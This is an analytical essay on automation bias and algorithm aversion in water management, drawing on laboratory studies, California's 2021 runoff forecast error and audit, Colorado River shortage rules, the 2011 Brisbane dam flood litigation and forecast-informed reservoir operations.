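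An old climate baseline resembles those outbreak records because it overrepresents some conditions and underrepresents others. The comparison is limited, since the participants were lay people doing a short online task. But it suggests one way that people who check a model may come to share its faults, even if they never lived through the years the model was fitted to.

### Responsibility feels shared

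After Skitka's flight experiment, the students in the aided group filled in a questionnaire. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks had missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). Both correlations are substantial for a questionnaire (1 would be a perfect match). But the students answered after doing the tasks, so those who had relied on the aid may simply have described what they had done. The data also come from only 39 people.

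Adding a second person does not necessarily make up for the first person's inattention. Skitka ran a further experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot, with both members responsible for monitoring events. The pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone. One possible reason is social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard when others share a task. The co-pilots were also busy with a sheet of multiplication problems, so the experiment does not show how well an undistracted reviewer would do.

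Engineering firms and insurers often ask a second person to approve a calculation. If the reviewer assumes that the analyst has checked the model, and the analyst assumes that the model's developer has, their signatures may make the output look verified even though nobody has compared it with independent evidence.

### When people reject good advice

People also ignore automated advice that would have helped them. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human. People who had seen the model err tended to abandon it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

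A recent study measured both kinds of error in one task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail, then received advice and could change the answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, where people could check the answer themselves, the researchers reported these results:

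| Share of trials | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By this count, people in both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the table's figures for the public cover 1,592 trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that the public should have completed, about 1,580. The comparison therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer, where keeping that answer was not a rejection of the advice. The researchers also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them rather than because they distrusted the AI.

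In trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers' model predicted that cadets would follow its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both rates are much lower than the 65% among Skitka's students, who had several tasks to do at once and did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the aid's advice. The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the study cannot establish that, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52%. Since there were only two possible answers, much of the public was close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice.

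Across these experiments, people are more likely to accept a wrong output when they are busy, when the tool has performed consistently, when checking or correcting its output takes a lot of work, and when they have no answer of their own. They are more likely to reject a good output when they have already committed to an answer or have just seen the tool fail. Cadets were also influenced by how the adviser, human or AI, was described. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public's responses.

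In a busy spring after ten years of good forecasts, a water manager may therefore accept a forecast that should be questioned, while the same manager may reject a sound one soon after a conspicuous failure.

### Why a slowly failing aid is hard to catch

A sudden failure is conspicuous and can change how people treat a tool at once, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never include an event that prompts them to reconsider. It can mislead even an unbiased person who keeps a perfect record of the tool's performance. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

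Suppose a forecaster wants to know how often the runoff falls inside the model's published range, which should contain it nine times out of ten. Before seeing any results, the forecaster considers every reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely. (Statisticians call this a uniform prior.) After h hits and m misses, the best estimate of the reliability is

(h + 1) / (h + m + 2)

In the first 30 years the runoff falls inside the range 28 times, so the estimate is 29/32, or about 91%. Then the climate shifts and the true reliability drops to 50%. The runoff falls outside the range in five of the next ten years, which gives the forecaster 33 hits and seven misses in 40 years and an estimate of 34/42, or 81%. The range still looks fairly dependable, though it is now right only half the time. If half of all later outcomes kept missing, the estimate would take 33 years from the shift to fall to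 70%, and 98 years to reach 60%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the forecaster is wrong to weight all 40 years equally, because that makes sense only if the model's reliability has never changed. The forecaster is treating the model's track record as stationary, which is the same assumption the model uses for the river.

Looking at the last ten years separately would expose the problem. If the range were still 91% reliable, five or more misses in ten years would happen only about 0.1% of the time. But the forecaster has to think of doing this, and in the early years there is less evidence. After four years with two misses, the estimate has fallen only to 86%, and the forecaster may have a plausible excuse for each miss, such as a freak storm or a faulty gauge.

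Using only the last ten years would bring the estimate down to 50%, the true value, but it would also cause false alarms. Even when a range is still 91% reliable, nearly a quarter of ten-year periods contain two or more misses, which would lower the estimate to 75% or less. A forecaster who reacted every time would often lose confidence in a sound model, which is how algorithm aversion starts. No choice of window avoids both errors when there is only one outcome a year.

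Real people do not update their trust by formula. In experiments, a failure they notice affects their trust more than a run of successes, which should help them react sooner than this forecaster, provided they notice the misses. If the agency never compares its old ranges with what happened, or if the misses are too small to cause a shortage, a real forecaster may remember 40 good years.

### From the laboratory to forecasts, premiums and pipes

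The error rates in these experiments should not be applied directly to water agencies, insurers or engineering firms. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted a gauge was plainly a mistake. In practice, the evidence against an output, such as a soil moisture reading or a rival forecast, is also uncertain. The students also took part for course credit, while professionals usually have more time, colleagues to consult and a reputation to lose. The pathologists are a closer match because they were experts estimating a quantity, but they too judged each case alone and received no penalty for errors.

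Anchoring seems the most likely to carry over to these fields, since it requires only that people see the model's number before they settle on their own. Divided attention is mainly a risk in control rooms. Loss of skill is plausible wherever software does work people once did by hand, though the measurements come from medicine. The few experiments on underwriters and design teams give more direct evidence about those jobs.

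The largest difference is the speed of feedback. Skitka's students faced 100 events in about 67 minutes. A forecaster who issues one seasonal outlook a year would need 100 years to see as many outcomes, and both the climate and the model would change in that time. The forecaster at least learns within months how much water arrived. An insurer counts its claims every year, but a year without a hurricane is little evidence of whether the model has the right probability for a severe one.

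An engineer who sizes a storm drain may retire before any storm tests the design. The engineer then trusts the rainfall table because an agency produced it, the code requires it and colleagues use it, not because they have seen it work. They may never see the table make a mistake, which is what turned Dietvorst's participants against a model.

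## Runoff forecasts that decide who gets water

The California forecast that went wrong in 2021 appears in Bulletin 120, a publication of the state's Department of Water Resources. Farmers use the forecast to choose crops, and cities use it to plan conservation. Under regulations, contracts and dam licences, its figures also determine how much water an operator must release or may keep. An error can therefore affect people who never chose to trust the forecast.

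### From the snowpack to a delivery

For the March 2026 runoff forecast, the California Department of Water Resources (2026) and its partners measured the snow at 219 fixed sites, some with records going back more than 110 years, and took daily readings from 108 automatic sensors. Forecasters combine these measurements with the rain and runoff so far. In 2021, they generally used historical medians for the months ahead, then put all the figures into a statistical equation fitted to past runoff. The forecast therefore relied on past data for both the equation's coefficients and the weather still to come.

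The forecast is a median and an 80% range for runoff from April to July. In March 2021, for example, the median for flow into Lake Shasta was 1.2 million acre-feet and the range was 0.97 to 1.52 million.

For the Sacramento Valley, the state then calculates an index from the runoff at four points, in millions of acre-feet:

index = 0.4 × April–July runoff + 0.3 × October–March runoff + 0.3 × last year's index

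Last year's index is capped at 10 in the calculation. A year is "wet" if its index is 9.2 or more, "above normal" if it is above 7.8, "below normal" if it is above 6.5, "dry" if it is above 5.4, and "critical" otherwise.

The year's class helps determine how much fresh water must flow through the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta and how salty the water there may become. The State Water Project and the federal Central Valley Project must jointly meet these standards. If the forecast puts the year in too wet a class, they may have to release more water from their reservoirs or pump less from the Delta.

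The remaining water can go to storage or to customers. The State Water Project supplies about 27 million people through 29 cities, counties and water districts, and each year it promises these agencies a percentage of their contracted water. According to the California Legislature's *SB 224* (2025), an analysis of a bill on the forecasts, the project promised 10% at the start of the 2024 season, 30% in March and 40% in April.

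A small forecast error can have a large effect if it moves the year into a different class. Overestimating the April–July runoff by one million acre-feet raises the index by 0.4. The three middle classes are 1.1 to 1.4 points wide, so if the true index is equally likely to fall anywhere within them, an error of that size would put the year in too wet a class roughly one time in three. In March 2026 the forecast index was 7.83, just inside "above normal". A runoff forecast about 75,000 acre-feet lower would have changed the class, yet the range for Lake Shasta alone had been 550,000 acre-feet wide in March 2021.

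The state builds some caution into the San Joaquin Valley's index by using a runoff figure that it expects the river flow to exceed in three years out of four, instead of the median forecast. But a low forecast is cautious only for people who want to keep water in storage. Dam licences usually require larger releases for wildlife when the forecast is higher, so an underestimate can leave fish with less water than the river could have supplied.

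### The error of 2021

In 2021 the department's forecasts for the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions fell every month, but 3.5 million acre-feet arrived, less than any of the medians:

| Edition | Median forecast (million acre-feet) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0 | 100% |
| March | 6.0 | 71% |
| April | 5.7 | 63% |
| May | 4.0 | 14% |

The California State Auditor found that even the low end of the 80% range in the April 2021 runoff forecast was 385,000 acre-feet too high. Only the May range included the actual runoff. The median forecasts were wrong by more than 100% in 2021, compared with about 20% to 50% on average in the previous four years.

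The weather probably caused some of this error. The equation used historical medians as inputs for the months ahead, so it could not account for an unusually dry spring. Two other forecasters, the federal California Nevada River Forecast Center (CNRFC) and the Turlock Irrigation District, also predicted too much water that year, although their models accounted for factors such as temperature and soil moisture. The auditor did not calculate how much of the department's error came from the weather and how much from the missing soil data.

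The documented harm was much smaller than the error. The Sacramento Valley was already in the "critical" class in February, so later reductions in the forecast could not lower it further, and the forecast did not tighten the Delta standards. If the previous year had been wetter, the same error might have changed the class.

El Dorado Irrigation District's licence links its required streamflows to the median forecast. The district's director of operations estimated that the April forecast prevented it from storing 925 acre-feet, about what 2,750 households use in a year. The auditor examined three licences that link required streamflows to the forecasts. Two used the median, one from the February forecast and the other from the April forecast. Their operators had to act before the more accurate May forecast appeared.

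### What the forecasters knew

The department had recognised the problem by October 2008, when it wrote that historical patterns were no longer enough to forecast the state's water and that it would need to recalibrate its models more often and develop new ones. In 2010 it hired the US Geological Survey to build models for selected watersheds, but abandoned the models in 2019. A manager told the auditor that they had taken too long to develop and were too complex to run and update.

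Meanwhile, a 2018 presentation by the department showed that the old method's errors had increased in most river basins since 1997, possibly because of climate change. Since 2013 the department had also helped pay for flights that measured the snowpack. Its equation could not use these measurements directly, so staff used them to adjust the snow figures by hand.

After CNRFC's staff pointed to dry soil in March 2021, the department lowered its median runoff forecast by only 0.3 million acre-feet from March to April.

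The 2021 forecast clearly meets the first two of the four conditions for a possible case of automation bias. It also seems to meet the third, because the staff already adjusted the equation's inputs by judgment, which suggests they had some freedom to depart from it. The fourth is doubtful, because they had tried to correct the model for dry soil.

They could have lowered the median by hand or published CNRFC's figure beside their own. Without notes on whether they considered this, it's impossible to tell whether the equation's output anchored them or they doubted they could justify a different number. Blind trust does not explain the agency's longer delay in replacing its method, because it had publicly questioned that method for 13 years.

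The comparison with other agencies supports the auditor's view that a better forecast was possible, though the record is short. From 2017 to 2021, CNRFC's February medians were about as inaccurate as the department's, but its later ones were more accurate, especially in the three dry years. Turlock's forecasts were not consistently more accurate than the department's. Modelling temperature and soil moisture therefore does not guarantee a better forecast, and it is unclear from the two agencies' records which feature of CNRFC's method made its later forecasts more accurate.

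The department rejected the charge that it had been slow to account for climate change. Its director, Karla Nemeth, said that no single model produces the forecast and that forecasters need time to develop tools for conditions outside historical experience. The manager of the forecasting unit argued that judging the forecasts by their medians alone was misleading because the department publishes a range, and his formal goal was for the actual runoff to fall within it.

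This defence of the forecasters is reasonable, but it does not help someone whose licence refers only to the median. A range can also be correct but too wide to be useful. In February 2021 the range for the San Joaquin Valley covered three classes, from "critical" to "below normal".

### Older numbers in reservoir planning

Some of the figures the department used to run the State Water Project had received less scrutiny than Bulletin 120. Since at least 2005, the department had based its first estimate of each year's supply entirely on records for 1962 to 2002. Runoff around Lake Oroville, the project's largest reservoir, was about 20% higher in those years than in the ten years before the audit. The manager responsible agreed the data needed updating but said this took time, partly because the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the federal project, had to agree to the same assumptions.

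The monthly plans also included fixed volumes of water that had to flow through the Delta to protect water quality. The manager said these volumes were already in use when she took the job in 2005, and she thought they might have come from standards no longer in force. She had considered reviewing them, but other work took priority.

This case is closer to complacency than the runoff forecast is. Someone suspected that an inherited number was out of date and was apparently free to check it, but left it in place for years. It still does not meet the full test, because nobody had established that the volumes were wrong, and the old assumptions may have given adequate figures by chance.

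In 2019 the department raised its end-of-September storage target for Lake Oroville, partly because of climate change. The auditor put the increase at 60%, from 1 million to 1.6 million acre-feet, while the department described it as 23%. The model behind the new target used data only up to 2003 and did not account for climate change. Nemeth answered that it was the best tool available, and that managers did not make such decisions by "blindly applying the output of a model". The higher target suggests that they did use judgment. But the auditor pointed out that in 2008 the department had advised local agencies to plan for droughts at least 20% longer and more frequent than past ones, but had not done so itself.

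Claims about the department's judgment are hard to check because its records lack detail. In nine of the 14 months the auditor examined, the department released more water from Lake Oroville than its wildlife agreement required and did not adequately explain the amounts. The extra water may have been necessary to keep the Delta fresh enough. The manager said she could "piece together" the reasons from data on rainfall, pumping and water quality, but those data do not show which alternatives the staff considered or why they rejected them.

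### Reforms and a veto

The auditor recommended that the department compare its forecasts with actual runoff every year, publish the results and set criteria for deciding when a new model was ready. It also wanted written reasons for reservoir decisions. The department accepted the annual comparison but objected that many of the other recommendations would take staff and money away from water management. By May 2024, the auditor's follow-up, as the California Legislature summarised it, showed mixed progress:

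| Recommendation | Status in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Check the forecasts' accuracy every year | Complete |
| Adopt an updated forecasting model and procedures | Partial, with completion expected in five to ten years because of budget limits |
| Write a long-term drought plan | Complete |
| Record operating decisions and the reasons for them | Partial |
| Re-examine the data used to plan Lake Oroville's operations | Complete |
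| Review planning and operations every year | Complete |

The two unfinished items, the new model and the written reasons, were the most relevant to automation bias. The model would make it easier to act on evidence that the old equation could not use, and the written reasons would show whether people had weighed that evidence. At the time of the auditor's 2023 report, the department hoped to be using the new model by the water year starting in October 2024.

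Senate Bill 224 would have required the department to update its forecasting models and procedures for climate change by January 2027, publish the criteria for using a new model, and document the reasons for reservoir releases. The department estimated that the reports would cost about $119,000 a year. The Senate passed the bill with no votes against it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 224 on 3 October 2025. In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he called the bill unnecessary because the department had reported in June on how it had carried out the auditor's recommendations. The veto stood, and the bill failed on 2 March 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 224* (2025).

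Newsom's account of the audit is only partly accurate. In *Audit Request of the Department of Water Resources*, Gray (2022) alleged that poor data and models had led to the "over-release" of an estimated 700,000 acre-feet. Newsom wrote that the request had wrongly claimed an overestimate of runoff and a premature release, and that the auditor found no unnecessary release. But the auditor did find a large overestimate, which the department acknowledged. The auditor said the releases might have been necessary but the records were too poor to tell, so the audit neither confirms nor rules out the alleged loss.

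### How the 2026 forecasts fared

By early 2026 the department had replaced its 50-year historical baseline, which ended in 2015, with the 30 years from 1991 to 2020. Its forecasts also used weather predictions for up to ten days ahead and historical medians after that. *DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California*, by the department's director (Nemeth, 2026), also described a physics-based snow model called iSnobal for key watersheds, a tool for estimating soil moisture, and a dashboard that shows other organisations' runoff forecasts. The dashboard addresses the problem of March 2021 most directly, because staff can see a conflicting forecast without asking for it. Nemeth did not claim that a new model had replaced the old method everywhere.

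The March 2026 edition forecast 9.3 million acre-feet of runoff across the state from April to July, or 67% of average. When it was published on 9 March, the snowpack was half its usual size for 1 April. Record heat followed, and by 1 April the snowpack had fallen to 18% of average, the second-lowest figure since 1950, as Local News Matters reported.

April then brought more than twice the usual precipitation between the Feather and Merced rivers, according to CNRFC's *Water Resources Update* (2026), and runoff forecasts rose. The Public Policy Institute of California's *A Whiplash Spring and California's Water Supply* (2026) concluded that the wet April helped but did not make up for March.

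The department's March forecast for Lake Shasta's April–July inflow was 72% of average. On 11 May, the flow so far plus the median forecast for the rest of the season came to about 64%, based on figures from CNRFC (2026). The two agencies may use different years for their averages, so the real gap could be somewhat different. That gap is much smaller than the errors of 2021, but one lake is weak evidence that the method has improved. March heat and April rain also pushed runoff in opposite directions, which could have hidden errors in the forecast.

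The assumption that most of the useful runoff arrives between April and July also proved outdated that season. In March the department expected only 67% of average runoff for those months but 91% for the whole water year, because much of the winter's water had come as rain or early snowmelt. Nemeth explained that large reservoirs cannot keep much of this early water because they must leave space for floods. Even so, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reported that storage in the Central Valley Project's northern reservoirs in late May was 17% above its 15-year average. An accurate April–July forecast can therefore still give a farmer or a city a poor idea of the year's supply.

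The same shift in timing affected the state of Colorado. Its rivers carried 50% of their median flow from March to May 2026, but only 41% in April and May alone, according to *Remaining Period Forecasts Reduced Following Early Snowmelt*, from the federal Natural Resources Conservation Service. Comparing only the traditional months with the old median makes a year with early snowmelt look drier than it was.

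### Shortage tiers on the Colorado River

On the Colorado River, a projected reservoir level determines the cuts. Every month the Bureau of Reclamation publishes its 24-Month Study, a simulation of the main reservoirs for the next two years. Under guidelines adopted in 2007, the August edition's projection of Lake Mead's level on 1 January sets the following year's shortage tier:

| Projected level of Lake Mead (feet above sea level) | Combined cut to Arizona and Nevada (acre-feet) |
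|---|---|
| 1,050 to 1,075 | 333,000 |
| 1,025 to just under 1,050 | 417,000 |
| Below 1,025 | 500,000 |

A 2019 agreement added reductions, including some for California at lower reservoir levels. Reclamation declared the first shortage in August 2021, for 2022. In August 2025 it projected a level of about 1,056 feet, which put 2026 in the first shortage tier.

The August date limits the effect of errors in runoff forecasts, because by then the spring snowmelt has reached the reservoirs and the projection covers less than five months. Licences tied to California's February forecast are more exposed to these errors. Even with the August date, a difference of a few inches in the projected level can change the cuts by more than 80,000 acre-feet, because the cuts change abruptly at set boundaries.

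The second year of the 24-Month Study is much less certain, and cities and irrigation districts use it to judge whether deeper cuts are coming. The snow that will supply that year's runoff has not fallen yet, so the projections depend heavily on which historical years the modelers choose. The average yearly inflow to Lake Powell, upstream of Lake Mead, was about 10.8 million acre-feet in 1981–2010 but 9.6 million in 1991–2020, after adjusting for the operation of reservoirs further up the river. A planner who assumed an average year would have expected 1.2 million acre-feet more with the older baseline, more than twice the largest cut in the table.

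The newer baseline may not be right either, because it still includes the relatively wet 1990s, and an average of past years will lag behind current conditions for as long as the climate keeps getting drier. A shorter baseline reduces that lag but gives a few unusual years more influence. Conditions in 2026 were well below both averages. In May, the median forecast for inflow to Blue Mesa, a reservoir on a tributary above Lake Powell, was 18% of the historical median for May to July, according to NRCS's *Colorado Water Supply Forecasts Remain Well Below Median* (2026).

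Officials who apply a shortage tier are following a rule, so the tiers by themselves are not evidence of automation bias. The states accepted fixed triggers partly to avoid a new dispute over every dry year. The federal government can still intervene. In 2022 it held back 480,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell to protect the dam there, then based the shortage tier on what Lake Mead's level would have been with that water. It did so openly, and people could contest its reasons.

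The 2007 guidelines cover operations only through 2026. In January 2026 Reclamation published a draft environmental review of possible replacements without naming a preferred one. One option would base releases from Lake Powell on the river's natural flow over the previous three years. This would make releases less vulnerable to an optimistic forecast, but they would adjust late when conditions change. After three wet years, for instance, the rule would allow generous releases at the start of a drought.

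### Machine learning and satellite estimates

California brought machine learning into its forecasting before the new physics-based model was ready. Between June 2021 and February 2022, the department used machine learning to develop new statistical equations from the 30-year baseline. In September 2021 it also hired the University of California San Diego to build an experimental system that combines machine learning with a hydrological model and tracks soil moisture. The new equations use more recent data, but a 30-year record has only 30 spring runoff seasons. With so few outcomes, a flexible method can easily fit patterns that arose by chance.

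Users of these tools may not notice when a neural network replaces an equation from the 1990s. An irrigation district receives a median and a range from either one, and a licence that refers to "the forecast" gives both forecasts the same legal force.

Satellites can also influence allocation by estimating how much water people have used. OpenET, a public platform for the western United States, combines satellite images and weather data to estimate how much water evaporates from soil and plants. California's water regulator has allowed farmers in the Delta to report their diversions using such estimates in place of some direct measurements.

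*Assessing the accuracy of OpenET satellite-based evapotranspiration data to support water resource and land management applications* (Volk et al., 2024) compared OpenET's estimates with measurements from ground stations. On cropland, the monthly estimates differed from the measurements by about 17% on average. A field that used 100 acre-feet in a month could appear to have used 83 or 117. Many of these errors cancel out over a whole district or season, so the estimates are better suited to a regional water budget than to penalizing one farmer. A farmer with a meter can challenge a wrong estimate, but a farmer whose official record comes from the satellite may have nothing to compare it with.

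## Dam operators between forecasts, manuals and memory

In a reservoir built for both water supply and flood control, space kept empty for the next flood cannot hold water for the next drought. Operators who release water ahead of a storm that never comes have wasted it. If they wait too long, they may have to release far more when the river downstream is already high. Garcia and colleagues point out that heavier storms and longer dry spells increase the need for both empty space and stored water, while the reservoir stays the same size.

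In 2021, California's water users suffered because people followed a forecast. Ten years earlier, engineers in Brisbane were accused of giving forecasts too little weight.

### The Brisbane flood of 2011

Wivenhoe Dam supplies Brisbane with water and protects it from floods, but about half of the river's catchment lies downstream of the dam, beyond the operators' control. A release takes about 16 hours to reach Moggill, a gauge just upstream of the urban areas. The dam's flood manual treated flows above 4,000 cubic metres a second there as damaging to the city.

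The manual ranked the safety of the dam first, urban areas second and rural bridges third. The lake's predicted level determined which aim governed releases. When its water supply storage was full, the lake stood at 67 metres above sea level. If the engineers expected the lake to rise past 68.5 metres, protecting the city took priority over keeping bridges open. Above 74 metres, the safety of the dam came first.

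The NSW Court of Appeal's judgment in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) sets out the forecasts and the rain recorded in three catchments above Wivenhoe. The four-day totals below are sums of its daily figures, and the forecast and rainfall periods may differ by some hours.

| January 2011 | One-day forecast (mm) | Rain that day (mm) | Four-day forecast (mm) | Rain over four days (mm) |
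|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 20–30 | 24–28 | 50–150 | 273–394 |
| 8th | 30–50 | 11–53 | 100–300 | 263–488 |
| 9th | 40–60 | 124–210 | 75–300 | 243–440 |

The engineers opened the main gates on the afternoon of 7 January. Until the evening of 9 January, they held releases to roughly 1,200 to 1,400 cubic metres a second to keep two bridges open. On the morning of the 9th, one engineer warned colleagues by email that forecast rain could send 500 million to 1 billion cubic metres of water into the lake within three days, but added that the rain might not come. The engineers met that afternoon and kept to their plan.

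By eight the next morning, water was entering the lake at about 10,000 cubic metres a second. On 11 January the engineers had to release up to 7,460 cubic metres a second to protect the dam, and on 12 January the flow at Moggill peaked at about 10,700.

### What the courts decided

The owner of a flooded sporting goods store led a class action against the four engineers' three employers: SunWater, the State of Queensland and Seqwater, which also owned the dam. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the trial judge in the Supreme Court of New South Wales found all three liable. He held that the manual, which the engineers had drafted themselves, required them to use rainfall forecasts in choosing a strategy and guiding releases, and that they had systematically failed to apply it. In his view, they had planned as if the rain forecast above the dams would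 not fall, while allowing for the rain forecast below them.

In September 2021 the NSW Court of Appeal overturned the finding against Seqwater, but it upheld the trial judge's view that the engineers had to take forecasts into account, including those for four days ahead. The main findings of negligence failed because they relied on the assumption that the engineers had to predict the lake's level as if they would release no water. The appeal judges held that the manual did not require this. Assuming no releases raises the predicted level, and so gives the city priority over the bridges sooner.

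The judges also applied a Queensland law that protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. Nobody had given evidence that the engineers' conduct was that unreasonable. This is much weaker than finding that the engineers were right. They agreed that one of Seqwater's engineers had conceded at trial that, on what he knew by 11 a.m. on 9 January, releases should have increased.

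In April 2022, Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal, InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reported. By then Queensland and SunWater had agreed to pay A$440 million, according to Lawyerly's *High Court declines Queensland floods class action appeal*. Because they settled before the hearing, the appeal did not test the findings against them.

The Brisbane engineers had a flood model that they could run with or without forecast rain, and they mostly based their gate decisions on runs that counted only rain already on the ground. They also used the four-day forecasts to estimate possible inflows. Their error, if it was one, was to give more weight to one computed figure than to another, so algorithm aversion is a poor description of the case. Seqwater's engineers were also following a strategy set by a more senior colleague, and the appeal judges thought it unrealistic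 to expect one of them to flood the bridges on his own authority.

Following the forecasts would have helped only partly. On 7 January, even the top of the four-day forecast range was well below the rain that followed. Two of the alternative release plans that the trial judge accepted would have reduced the peak at Moggill to about 8,300 cubic metres a second, still twice the damaging level, and those plans relied on the assumption that the appeal judges rejected. Even with no releases, rain below the dam would have pushed the flow past 5,000 cubic metres a second.

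### Whether drought shaped the decisions

Garcia and colleagues suggest that the engineers showed availability bias, the tendency to judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. The flood came at the end of the decade-long Millennium drought, when operators had struggled to supply enough water and had little reason to think about floods. On this account, memories of the drought made the engineers overestimate the risk of a water shortage and underestimate the risk of a flood.

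The researchers present this as a possibility, and the court records contain other explanations. The engineers wrote in their notes and messages that they restricted releases to keep bridges open, which they could have done without fearing drought. The manual also supported keeping the lake full, since it stated that there was no reason for the dams not to be full after a flood.

Garcia and colleagues also rely on the 2019 judgment when they fault the engineers for disregarding forecasts and not lowering the lake below its full supply level before the flood. The NSW Court of Appeal later held that the engineers had no obligation to lower it that far. Drought may still have affected how the engineers weighed the risks, but their choices alone can't establish that.

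The public may also have been biased. After the dam was completed in the 1980s, many people considered Brisbane flood-proof, and the city expanded across the floodplain. Many residents in 2011 had not lived through the previous great flood, in 1974. Garcia and colleagues argue that a dam that prevents ordinary floods also removes the experience that would keep people prepared for a rare one.

### Four simulated operators at Lake Mendocino

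To explore the effect of memory more formally, Garcia and colleagues simulated Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California that also serves both purposes. They modelled the operator as a controller that adjusts releases to bring storage towards the level in the operating rules. In outline,

adjustment = K₁ × gap + K₂ × memory + K₃ × rate of change of the gap

The gap is the difference between actual and target storage, and the K values set how strongly the operator responds to each term. In an ordinary controller, the middle term adds up past gaps. The researchers replaced it with accumulated damage from past floods or water shortages, and compared four operators:

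- The "perfectly rational" operator has no memory term and follows the rules strictly.
- The "salience" operator expects the most severe past disaster to happen again.
- The "gambler's fallacy" operator expects the most frequent kind of disaster to happen again.
- The "availability" operator expects the most recent disaster to happen again.

The study compared each simulated operator's storage with the observed storage from 1995 to 2020. The perfectly rational operator fitted worst, while those influenced by frequent or recent disasters fitted reasonably well. In spring 2007, for example, the real operator stored more water than the rules allowed, perhaps because of an earlier drought.

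The researchers say they did not aim to prove that any particular bias was present. The result is reasonable evidence that operators did not follow the rules mechanically, but much weaker evidence of why they didn't. Adding a term to a model is likely to improve its fit somewhat, whatever the term represents. The simulated operators also had no weather forecasts, so if a real operator kept extra water because the coming week looked dry, the model could attribute that decision to memory.

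The last two years of the comparison are also a problem, because extra storage in those years was part of an experiment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls flood releases at the lake, had by then approved departures from the rules to test the use of forecasts. A stronger test would fit the four operators to one part of the record and see which best predicts the rest, or compare operators with different histories facing the same storm.

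### What river forecasters add to a model

People often help produce the forecasts that dam operators receive. Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting*, found that agencies relied more on automation for flash floods, which leave little time for human judgment, and for long-range outlooks, which need many calculations to express uncertainty. Agencies relied on it less for forecasts of river floods over the next few days, because forecasters had to talk to meteorologists and dam operators, and because models struggled to represent what people do to a river. A model may simulate the rain correctly and still miss an operator's decision to open a gate upstream.

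Pagano and colleagues warned that automation changes people's roles and can change their behaviour for the worse, and that people may misjudge the quality of automated guidance. Hydrologists had written almost nothing about this, although meteorologists had discussed it for decades.

The forecaster's contribution is still hard to measure. *Community HydroAgent* describes expert judgment as a second safeguard for flood forecasts, but also as the part that agencies find hardest to write down, check independently or teach to a successor. The paper proposes formalising that expertise in AI-run workflows. This could leave a clearer record of each adjustment to a forecast, but rules learned from experienced forecasters may also preserve their outdated habits.

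*Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026) presents a method for translating an AI model's internal signals into hydrological concepts, so that officials can compare a prediction with what they know about floods before issuing a warning. The researchers tested whether a network could reconstruct the size of a flood from those concepts. This tests the information in the explanation, but not whether forecasters would catch more errors. A familiar explanation can also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

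### Letting a forecast change the rules

The Corps has traditionally favoured observed conditions over forecasts in its rules, much as the Brisbane engineers did. A Corps official explained in UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir* that the old manual for Lake Mendocino required operators to release water to make room for the next storm, even when the forecast was dry.

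*Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) describes the manual that the Corps approved for Lake Mendocino in October 2025, the first to formally let the operator take forecasts into account. The boundary between supply and flood space is still 68,400 acre-feet in the flood season, but the operator may keep up to 11,650 acre-feet more when forecasts indicate that it is safe. That is about a quarter of the flood space, and the rest does not depend on this discretion.

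The forecast must give three to five days' warning of a major storm, because the operator needs two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. If the forecast predicts a storm that does not arrive, the operator loses water that the old rules would have required the dam to release anyway. If it misses a storm, the lake has less empty space when the flood begins.

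In the 2020 water year, the third driest in a 127-year record, the method increased storage by 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet, according to UC San Diego. In the 2025 water year, operators lowered the lake five times in response to forecasts. In mid-April 2026, after the seasonal storage limits had begun to rise, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. Without the method, it would have held less than 68,000, an official said in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026). At nearby Lake Sonoma, a temporary version has added 8% to storage since 2023, and Sonoma Water, the regional supplier, aims to have a permanent manual there by 2030.

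Talbot and Yeates, who lead the Corps's work on the method, value the extra water supply at three pilot reservoirs from 2020 to 2026 at $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research and development. There is much less evidence on flood safety, because the trials at Lake Mendocino have covered only eight water years. A flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 92% chance of not occurring in eight years, so the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence of safety in the largest storms.

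### A different kind of reliance

Garcia and colleagues argue that rules based on current observations and forecasts can limit availability bias, because they specify how operators should use new information. El Dorado Irrigation District's licence tied its streamflows to a forecast, but the Lake Mendocino manual limits the bias only partly, because it permits extra storage without requiring it. When the forecast is ambiguous, an operator there can still keep more water for fear of drought, or release it because they remember a flood.

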